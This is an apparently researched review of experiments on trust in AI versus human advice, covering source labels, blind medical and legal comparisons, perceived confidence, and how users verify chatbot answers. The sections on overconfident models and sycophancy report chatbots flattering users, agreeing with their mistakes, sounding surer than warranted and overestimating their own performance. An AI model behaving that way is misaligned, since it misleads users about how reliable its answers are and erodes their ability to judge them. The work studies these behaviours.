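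Half the participants read advice that matched common expectations, which was to cut down on saturated fat and to seek emergency care at once. The other half read advice that sounded wrong but the researchers considered accurate. In this version, full-fat dairy products were acceptable as part of a diet with fewer carbohydrates, and the recommended treatment was for acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The table shows how much each factor raised the average ratings.

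| Comparison | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Patient should follow it (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse instead of AI nurse | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Human nurse instead of ChatGPT | +0.32 | +0.14 |
| Expected instead of surprising advice on diet | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Expected instead of surprising advice on chest discomfort | +0.48 | +0.41 |

For chest discomfort, people's view of what the patient should do depended more than twice as much on whether the advice sounded right as on whether it came from a human. This is probably because lay people have little basis for judging what a nurse or a chatbot knows, but nearly everyone has beliefs about fatty food and heart attacks and can compare advice with them, whatever its source. Surprising advice reduced the credibility of the nurse and the two AIs by about the same amount.

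Comparing advice with prior beliefs works well when those beliefs are right, but when they are wrong it leads people to rely too little on correct advice, from a professional as much as from a chatbot. The larger effect for chest discomfort is partly sensible, however, because a cautious person should require more evidence before accepting the riskier recommendation. A patient wrongly advised to stay at home may die, while an unnecessary trip to the emergency room wastes only time and money.

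The sizes of these effects also depend on which advice and which expert the researchers chose. More startling advice would probably have lowered the ratings further, and a famous cardiologist might have had a larger advantage over ChatGPT than a nurse did. The experiment therefore shows only that the content of advice can matter more than its source.

The specialist label again made no difference overall. People rated the AI nurse's competence at 4.82 out of 7, ChatGPT's at 4.88 and the human nurse's at 5.6. People who were more sceptical of medicine, for example those who agreed that they understood their own health better than most doctors do, tended to rate the AI nurse somewhat higher. But the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in its ratings, and there was no such link for ChatGPT.

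### Comparisons with the source hidden

To test whether people prefer the way chatbots write, researchers need real answers from both sources rather than identical texts, and they hide who wrote them. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) compared doctors' replies to 150 medical questions on HealthTap, an online health service, with answers to the same questions from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Four physicians judged 56% of GPT-3's answers to be highly accurate and put the other 44% in a low-accuracy group, which included answers they considered doubtful or wrong.

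In one experiment, 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about what they would get by chance. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing that some came from an AI.

| | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
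| Completeness (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants reliably preferred the accurate AI answers to the doctors' on the first three measures. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. The inaccurate AI answers did about as well as the doctors' on every measure.

Participants probably preferred the AI answers partly because they were clearly written. They found them easier to understand, and some of the doctors had typed in haste. One doctor's reply, about taping the fingers for American football, contained several misspellings. When someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained in technical terms that the surgery treats something else. GPT-3 answered in one simple sentence that it might help but was "not guaranteed" to.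 A reader without medical knowledge could easily prefer GPT-3's answer.

Preferring the AI's answers overall was not clearly a mistake, because six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing their source found no reliable difference in accuracy between the doctors' and the AI's. More worryingly, people were poor at telling accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. Their trust was only 0.20 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI was inaccurate.

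Physicians may also respond to labels. Three who knew which answers came from the AI rated those answers lower for accuracy and completeness than other physicians who had rated them blind. Individual differences between the raters could explain part of the gap.

Shekar and colleagues also gave 100 lay people the answers with randomly assigned labels. Most ratings hardly changed, but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's. The same label didn't have this effect on the inaccurate AI answers. The researchers tested many combinations on a small group, so this pattern could easily be chance.

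*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT and British lawyers on 18 questions about traffic, planning and property. In one, a tenant's landlord had allowed a dog and later threatened eviction because of it. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants saw whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written the advice, and half did not. The researchers then repeated the version without labels with 78 new people.

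| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |
| Source hidden, repeated (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |

ChatGPT's lead was statistically significant in both groups that did not know the source, but in the group that did know, it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

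Schneiders and colleagues measured people's confidence in the advice but not whether it was accurate. One of their examples shows how a lay reader can miss an important difference in quality. A man received a ticket under what his child called the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and described what Section 5(1)(a) of that law supposedly prohibits. The lawyer suspected the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which has different rules, and pointed out an ambiguity in the story. Most readers couldn't tell which account of the law was correct, and correcting the question can seem less helpful than answering it directly.

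In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the lawyers' writing from ChatGPT's more often than chance. The people who preferred ChatGPT's advice may therefore sometimes have recognised its style and liked it anyway. The lawyers worked without pay and tried to be brief, so a paying client might have received more thorough advice.

### A conversation with a chatbot or a stranger

Users can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, which they can't do with a printed answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with live conversations and 572 participants. Decision-makers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before choosing, some discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest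 had no discussion. The researchers told everyone truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

The experiment compares a chatbot with a layperson rather than an expert. The human advisers were ordinary participants in the same online study and are counted among the 572. They had no training in charity work or finance, and there is no evidence that they knew more about malaria than the people they advised.

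Participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. A random person advised by the chatbot would give a higher trust rating than one advised by a human about 74% of the time, by the same calculation as for the doctor's label. Participants also considered the chatbot more rational and its advice more convincing.

The chatbot wrote more in the conversations, averaging 525 words compared with about 65 for the human advisers. It more often shared facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendations, and it probably sounded more confident. By the researchers' count, 87% of the chatbot advisers endorsed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the human ones. People noticed this agreement, but the more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they found that adviser. The chatbot may therefore have received some of its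 higher ratings because it agreed with people.

Only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed their partner was human. The others suspected an AI, despite the researchers' assurances. When Maier and colleagues excluded the doubters, the chatbot's advantage in trustworthiness remained.

The higher ratings did not lead to different decisions. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The results are compatible with the chatbot lowering the average by as much as about £10 or raising it by as much as about £1, compared with no advice, so the experiment doesn't rule out an influence.

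Maier and colleagues suggest that donations were similar because the chatbot and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers asked the same model directly what it would do, it chose to give away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its recommendations moved towards the views of the people it was advising. A more trusted adviser won't change many decisions if it mostly recommends what people were already inclined to do.

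The choice also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the advice too much or too little. On a factual question, the same gap in trust could have led to different decisions.

### Trusting one source and asking another

Outside an experiment, people also decide whom to ask, and they don't always ask the source they trust most. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students turned to AI more often, but they trusted teachers and teaching assistants more because these people knew the subject and where students struggle.

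Students who asked a teacher risked being embarrassed or seeming incompetent. One student liked being able to check an AI's answers "privately without anyone judging me". Another called AI terrible at maths but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

Eight interviews can reveal a reason for people's behaviour, but not how common that reason is. Pal and colleagues also use "reliance" mainly to mean how often students turn to a source, not whether they accept its answers. A student who distrusts an AI but asks it 20 questions and checks the answers may be using it well. If the student skips the checks, the same frequent use leads to over-reliance, and persuading the student to trust AI less won't make it easier to ask a teacher.

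Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, found a similar mismatch among 55 university students in Colombia. The students reported more trust in their peers (3.58) than in AI (3.16). But when they chose a guide for each of 30 situations, they picked AI 28% of the time, more often than peers and second only to adults (35%). They favoured AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted other people less chose AI more often. The options included no professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, so the study is better evidence about everyday advice than about expert advice.

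Many patients consult both a chatbot and a doctor about the same problem. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reports interviews with 48 Chinese adults who had asked an AI about symptoms. They used the AI before an appointment to judge how serious the problem was and to prepare questions, and afterwards to understand what the doctor had told them.

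In January 2026, Ding and Wang surveyed 546 people who had recently used AI for symptoms and had also seen a health professional. People who rated the AI's explanations one point higher on a five-point scale rated their understanding of diagnoses 0.65 points higher. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.20 points more trust in doctors. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.13 points between ratings of the AI's explanations and trust in doctors. The link is weak, but it suggests that people can trust one source more without trusting the other less.

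The survey can't show that AI causes people to trust doctors more, since people who give generous ratings would produce the same pattern. It also left out anyone who had used AI and then not seen a professional. That excludes people who replace their doctor with a chatbot, the group most likely to trust doctors less.

### How the results fit together

The experiments disagree about which source people prefer mainly because they measure different things. Some give readers identical text labelled as coming from either a human or a chatbot, and readers favour the text labelled as human. Others hide who wrote each text, and in the medical and legal comparisons readers favoured the chatbot's.

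Schneiders and colleagues' first experiment allows a rough estimate of how much the labels and the writing each mattered. ChatGPT led the lawyers by 0.49 points when the source was hidden and by 0.12 when it was shown, so the labels apparently helped the lawyers by 0.37 points, not quite enough to cancel the appeal of ChatGPT's writing. This estimate is uncertain. In the repeat experiment, ChatGPT's lead without labels was 0.26, and if that was the true lead in the first experiment too, the labels helped the lawyers by only 0.14.

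The same reasoning explains why an ordinary person beat an AI in one experiment and lost badly in another. Teigen and colleagues gave the average citizen and the AI the same arguments, so the citizen benefited from being human. In the donation experiment, real members of the public wrote their own advice, and most wrote very little. The chatbot's longer, more informative messages outweighed any advantage the human advisers had.

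Participants in the label experiments were also not told how accurate each source was, so they had to rely on their own assumptions. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, showed how much this information matters by reanalysing the work of researchers who had concluded that patients always prefer a human. In the reanalysis, patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When patients knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred the AI.

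*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that looks for a similar pattern across the field. According to MIT Sloan, it covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. Otherwise, they prefer a human. Medical advice often seems to need a personal approach, which fits the lower ratings under an AI label. The donation experiment fits less well, since how much to give away is a personal question. But the chatbot adapted its recommendations to each person, while a stranger who writes 65 words doesn't offer much of a personal approach.

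*In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. Publishing a chatbot's accuracy figures may therefore persuade some people who now prefer a doctor's advice, but not others.

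## How users judge an answer by its confidence, fluency and agreement

Readers in the medical experiment by Shekar and colleagues trusted inaccurate answers almost as much as accurate ones. They had little medical knowledge to check the answers against. People with little knowledge of a subject can still judge an answer by how confident it sounds, how well it reads and whether it agrees with them.

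### Why manner is a better guide with people

People show how sure they are through explicit statements, response times, movements and tone of voice (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026, *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*). These signals are useful because people are generally more confident when they are more likely to be right. A customer who asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together can learn something from a pause, or from "let me look that up", without knowing any pharmacology.

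Unlike chatbots, professionals also risk their reputations when they sound surer than they are. Some sound certain about everything, but a customer who has known a pharmacist for years can allow for that.

A chatbot's reply contains few of these signals. The chatbot has no face and usually no voice, and an invented fact can read as smoothly as a true one, as the false author of the *Codex Seraphinianus* did. The time a reply takes depends on its length, the company's servers and how much reasoning the model does first.

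### Machines seem surer than people

Colombatto and Fleming tested whether people judge a machine to be more confident than a human who behaves identically. They ran seven experiments with 506 people in total and published their plans for each in advance. In the first, participants practised deciding which of two patches of random dots hid a faint striped pattern. They then watched "another person" and a "robot" do the same task, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed in each choice. The researchers generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, from an earlier participant's records.

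Later experiments gave both agents the fast, regular timing of a machine, replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm", or changed the task.

| Task | Confidence seen in the machine | Confidence seen in the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, human timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding the pattern, machine timing | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding the pattern, "computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
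| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

In the first experiment, participants attributed more confidence to right choices (55.3) than to wrong ones (44.6), and more to quick choices than to slow ones. Speed affected their ratings of the robot about a quarter more than their ratings of the person. Colombatto and Fleming warn that a fast reply could therefore make an AI system seem more confident than it should. Users might make the opposite mistake with chatbots that reason at length before answering, taking the delay for doubt when the extra reasoning has improved the answer.

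Prior beliefs also affected how confident an algorithm seemed. In the seventh experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. Both then got about 65% right, but participants still rated the one that had started better as more confident (58.9 compared with 55.1). If the same happens with chatbots, someone who has heard that a chatbot is an expert may find its replies more confident, and then treat that confidence as further evidence that the replies are right, even though it came from their prior belief.

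Beliefs about ability may also explain why the difference disappeared for emotions, which people may not expect machines to read well. When the agents judged emotions, people saw more confidence in whichever one they watched second. Some participants said the human's choices had surprised them, so the human's apparent mistakes may have improved their opinion of the algorithm.

In the fifth experiment, 52 people looked for the pattern themselves, then saw an adviser's choice and could change their own. When the two disagreed, the odds of switching were about four times as high with an algorithm as with another participant, although both advisers were equally accurate. This fits the research on algorithm appreciation, in which the human adviser is also usually a stranger and not an expert. Participants didn't rate the adviser's confidence, so the experiment can't show that the algorithm was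 persuasive because it seemed sure.

Participants in these experiments watched the agents make simple choices without explanation, whereas a chatbot writes paragraphs that may contain "probably" or "I'm not certain". The difference also shrank as people saw more of each agent's choices, though it didn't vanish. The experiments therefore show what people assume about machines before reading anything the machines write, and the effect on a real conversation could be smaller.

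### How readers' confidence compares with the model's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, studied the wording of a language model's answers and compared readers' confidence in those answers with the model's own. The researchers could measure the model's confidence because it assigns a probability to each possible next word. On multiple-choice questions, they used the highest probability it gave to any of the letters A to D. On trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

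Users usually don't see a model's confidence scores. The paper's 301 American participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In a made-up example from the paper, the model's confidence in its answer is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. The table gives the AUC, a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

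| Model | Questions | Answers right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 (Google) | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers had more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, so they contained information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

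To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into groups by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = average of |stated confidence − share of answers that were right|, weighted by the number of estimates in each group

If people give each answer in a group a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are right, their error for that group is 30 percentage points. For GPT-3.5's answers, readers' error was about 29 points. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from trusting the models too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

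### Longer answers and surer wording

Steyvers and colleagues then showed 179 other people answers in nine styles, which combined "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" with a long explanation, a short one or none. A typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and a short one 34, while a statement of certainty and an answer alone had about nine.

Readers responded strongly to the wording and had less confidence in answers that expressed uncertainty. They had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with no sign of a real difference.

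Length and fluency are reasonable signs that a human writer knows the subject. Someone who knows no physics would struggle to write 115 coherent words about colliding carts. But a language model can write such a paragraph as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements where the two already matched, for example where a reader had seen "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved in this subset. This was a simulation from existing data. No participant used a chatbot that worked this way, so the result does not show whether such wording helps in practice.

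The improvement did not make people's own answers better. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one, though outside an experiment they could look for one elsewhere.

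Readers probably don't overestimate the best models of late 2026 by this much. All three models are several generations old, and the researchers chose questions across the range of model confidence, which is why so many answers were wrong. A current model would answer far more of these questions correctly, and a reader who was 90% confident might be about right or even too cautious.

Users' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on whether the text shows doubt, not on how often the model is right. In 2026, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* found that most leading models still rarely decline to answer. If the obvious errors have gone, readers may even find the remaining ones harder to spot. The experiments used short questions with definite answers, so they provide little evidence about long, open-ended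 advice.

### Overconfident models

A model's confidence can mean its internal probabilities, the percentage it gives when asked, or the tone of its prose, and these don't always match. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the internal probabilities were too high on multiple-choice questions and slightly too low on trivia.

Chatbots often overestimate how well they have done on a task. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* describes a Carnegie Mellon study that compared chatbots with people on trivia, predictions and image recognition. People adjusted their estimates after doing badly, but the chatbots often failed to, and some became more overconfident. Gemini performed worst and rated itself highest, while ChatGPT came closer to human calibration. A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" may therefore learn less than they would by asking a person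 who has just made several mistakes.

*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people and language models both show a modest ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones when asked to rate their confidence as a percentage. The article also cites research in which people relied on a model most when it expressed high confidence and they had little themselves. This would be sensible if the model's expressed confidence were accurate.

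Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than their internal probabilities warrant. Developers train models partly on people's choices between alternative replies, and people tend to choose detailed explanations, so training may make replies more convincing without making them more accurate. Models also write one word at a time, so once a model has stated an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

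Users' preferences may also discourage companies from making chatbots sound less sure. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that people considered an AI system more useful when its stated confidence was high, and also when its confidence matched its accuracy. But low or badly matched confidence led them to reject even accurate suggestions, so a chatbot that hedged everything would reduce over-reliance but cause people to rely on it too little.

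Users can catch some confident errors easily. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o confidently answering "two" when asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", which anyone can check by counting the letters. A lay reader has no similarly easy way to check an equally confident answer about a drug interaction.

### When the chatbot agrees

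Agreement from another person is evidence if that person has reached the conclusion independently. Suppose a user choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

If the adviser always repeats what the user says, their agreement leaves the chance that the user is right at 60%. Agreement from an adviser who repeats the user half the time and answers independently the other half raises it only to 69%. A user who can't tell either adviser from one who always answers independently will give that adviser's agreement too much weight.

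Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively "sycophancy". One way to measure it is to ask a question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Any extra errors in the second version come from the stated belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* used this method and found that training models to sound warmer can make them less accurate and more likely to accept the user's mistake.

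*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports experiments on how agreement affects trust. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In a third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take one side or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after a supportive reply than after a critical one.

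| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source labelled (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends (1–7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply (1–7) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

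People treated agreement as a sign of competence, though it affected their trust less than it affected their view of the conflict. Many described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, those who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly influenced by its support.

That experiment labelled the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person's ability more, by 0.56 points, but the supportive replies changed their view of the conflict about equally under both labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly reports that warning labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

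The experiments had no neutral adviser. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The difference in trust could therefore reflect people's dislike of criticism as much as their liking for praise. A neutral reply would not easily have settled this, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took such replies as approval.

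### The comparison with Reddit

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with people and concluded that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On general advice questions, top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The researchers appear to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. They counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, but found the same pattern when they included the rest.

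In a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not resemble real conversations, and that people are also likely to flatter one another. Over dinner, a friend hearing about a quarrel would probably be gentler than a stranger judging it on a forum.

In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human comparison is imperfect. They defended theirs by arguing that people often expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider, and reported that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. It is still unknown how friends and relatives would compare. Live conversation with a stranger is a closer test, and Maier and colleagues reported that people in the donation experiment still rated the chatbot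 as more sycophantic than the human advisers (5.68 compared with 4.81).

Another of the *Science* figures needs more caution. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, compared with 0% for humans. The human figure is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. According to the preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with the writer about half the time. Showing that the models lean towards the user would also require their verdicts on posts where the forum had backed the writer.

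Meng's objection is weaker against the experiments on trust, which compared two kinds of AI reply and assigned people to them at random. But it does affect which advice counts as bad. Reddit users decided who was wrong in the imagined disputes, and nobody independently judged the real ones, so some participants who came away believing they were right may have been right.

Flattering language doesn't always lead to worse decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested an ordinary model on a broad set of decision tasks and found that its language was sycophantic. Yet on average, its advice made different people's choices converge, improved accuracy where there was a right answer, and left people more confident. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, people's choices converged less. They acknowledge that agreeing with users could do more harm on questions tied to their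 identity. A quarrel with a friend or relative may be closer to those questions than to ones with a right answer.

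## When users check an answer and what they learn from errors

Users can correct misplaced trust only if they find out which answers were wrong. Calculator users can spot a typing mistake when it produces an absurd total, such as a $4,000 restaurant bill for two. Human experts are harder to judge, but a failed treatment or a second doctor's disagreement can suggest that the first doctor was wrong. This feedback is imperfect, because a patient may credit a useless pill for curing a cold that would have gone away anyway.

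Users discover some chatbot errors when a recipe fails or a program crashes. But someone who asks why the Roman Republic fell may never return to the question. A plausible wrong answer will then seem correct, and may even raise that person's trust in the chatbot.

The errors that users find can also mislead them. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and a user checks only the 10 that seem odd and finds that four are wrong. The user may conclude that the chatbot is wrong 4% of the time and that its errors always look odd. Checking some ordinary-looking answers would correct both impressions, but only six of the other 90 answers are wrong, so the user would have to check about 15 to expect to find one error.

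### Checks in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to chatbot answers by combining two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from April 2023 to October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to let researchers use them.

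The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message and had a language model label 489,283 of these pairs. The main analysis used the 368,644 pairs in which the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check and the user's reply engaged with it.

Suppose a chatbot says an agency's official notice gives Friday as the application deadline. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" counts as checking the answer. One who replies "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging it, whether or not Monday is correct. One who asks which documents to attach counts as accepting it, even without saying so. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers and accepted the rest.

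These percentages are approximate. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 89% of those for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

Biswas and Lin also found broad appeals to authority, such as "research suggests" or "experts say", in 31.9% of qualifying answers. Only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. An appeal to unnamed research may make an answer sound well supported, but users can't look it up.

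The real gap is probably smaller. The software that searched for appeals to authority made mistakes, and correcting for them lowers the 31.9% to roughly 21%. The records also leave out links that users may have seen on screen. For example, only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search service that displays its sources, contained a web address. The figures are therefore better evidence of how chatbots write than of which links users could open.

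Expressions of doubt were only weakly linked to checking. The odds that a user would check an answer rather than accept it were 10% higher when it contained words of uncertainty, 23% higher when the chatbot suggested verifying it, and 83% higher when the chatbot refused a request. The chatbots may have used such language more often on difficult questions, so the wording may not have caused the checks.

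Users were also more likely to question answers frequently when they wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth with the most checking and challenging, where users questioned about 71% of answers or more. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help but 5.2% of those about writing. Part of the difference may be that users who run faulty code often get an error message within seconds, while a faulty paragraph produces none.

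Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Most of this gap comes from differences between conversations, such as the user, the topic or the quality of the model, rather than from users becoming suspicious after finding an error in the previous answer. When the researchers shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation, about three-quarters of the gap remained.

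### What the logs leave out

A user who confirms the Friday deadline on the agency's website, then returns to ask about documents, counts as accepting the answer, so the 71.3% is not the share of answers that people took on faith. Someone who finds a mistake and closes the chat doesn't appear in the data, because there is no next message to label. In the checks that do appear, users ask the chatbot to support its own claim, which is a weaker test than consulting an independent source.

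The logs also can't show whether users were right to accept an answer, because nobody marked the answers as true or false. Even when an answer was wrong, accepting it without checking may have been reasonable if the likely benefit of a check didn't justify the effort.

Surveys can cover checks made outside the chat, but people may misremember or exaggerate them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% selectively and 11% never. Some who said they checked everything also admitted accepting summaries uncritically.

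*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Only 8.64% of the 220 ChatGPT users it surveyed in Britain and the United States said they always checked. The two surveys recruited different people and asked different questions, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for users in general.

### Checking with web search at hand

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers elsewhere. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They made three of the six answers wrong on purpose. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot's answer was the mosquito, but the right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India.

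A button beside the chatbot opened Google's search results, and participants could use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. Most people checked either on every question or not at all. 82 participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. Some of the 63 consulted other AI tools instead, but 28% of all participants opened no outside source.

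Participants were no more likely to open an outside source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their habits largely determined whether they checked. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". In written comments afterwards, many said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but the wrong answers apparently sounded no worse than the right ones.

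People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. They were also more likely to agree with its answers, whether right or wrong. This helped them on the half of the questions that the chatbot answered correctly and hurt them on the rest, so trust had no reliable effect on their overall accuracy.

Yazan and colleagues interpret trust as an attitude that people brought to the experiment, but they measured it after the last question. By then, people who checked could have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, so their low trust may have been a result of checking as well as a cause. The same problem affects the finding in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) that the more often people inspected a chatbot's citations, the less they tended to trust its answers.

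People who believed a question was too hard for the chatbot were also more likely to visit ordinary websites. This belief protected them from wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. People who knew more about AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", didn't check more often, but they answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at weighing what they found.

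Visiting more ordinary websites didn't make participants more accurate. This is probably largely because the researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict and used common misleading search results as the wrong answers. On one question about plant species, even Wikipedia supported the chatbot's error. The researchers first planned to reuse questions that earlier chatbots had got wrong, but newer models answered most of them correctly. Many everyday questions would be easier to settle with a search than these, and leading chatbots in late 2026 are wrong far less than half the time.

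About half the participants used a "warm" version of the chatbot, which added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants. The increase for right answers was almost as large, though it fell just short of statistical significance, so warmth probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The warm version had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers.

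The experiment's participants may not represent ordinary users, because many people dropped out when asked to install the tracking extension. Some of those who stayed may have searched in another browser window, which would make them look more reliant than they were.

### Behaviour that marks heavy reliance

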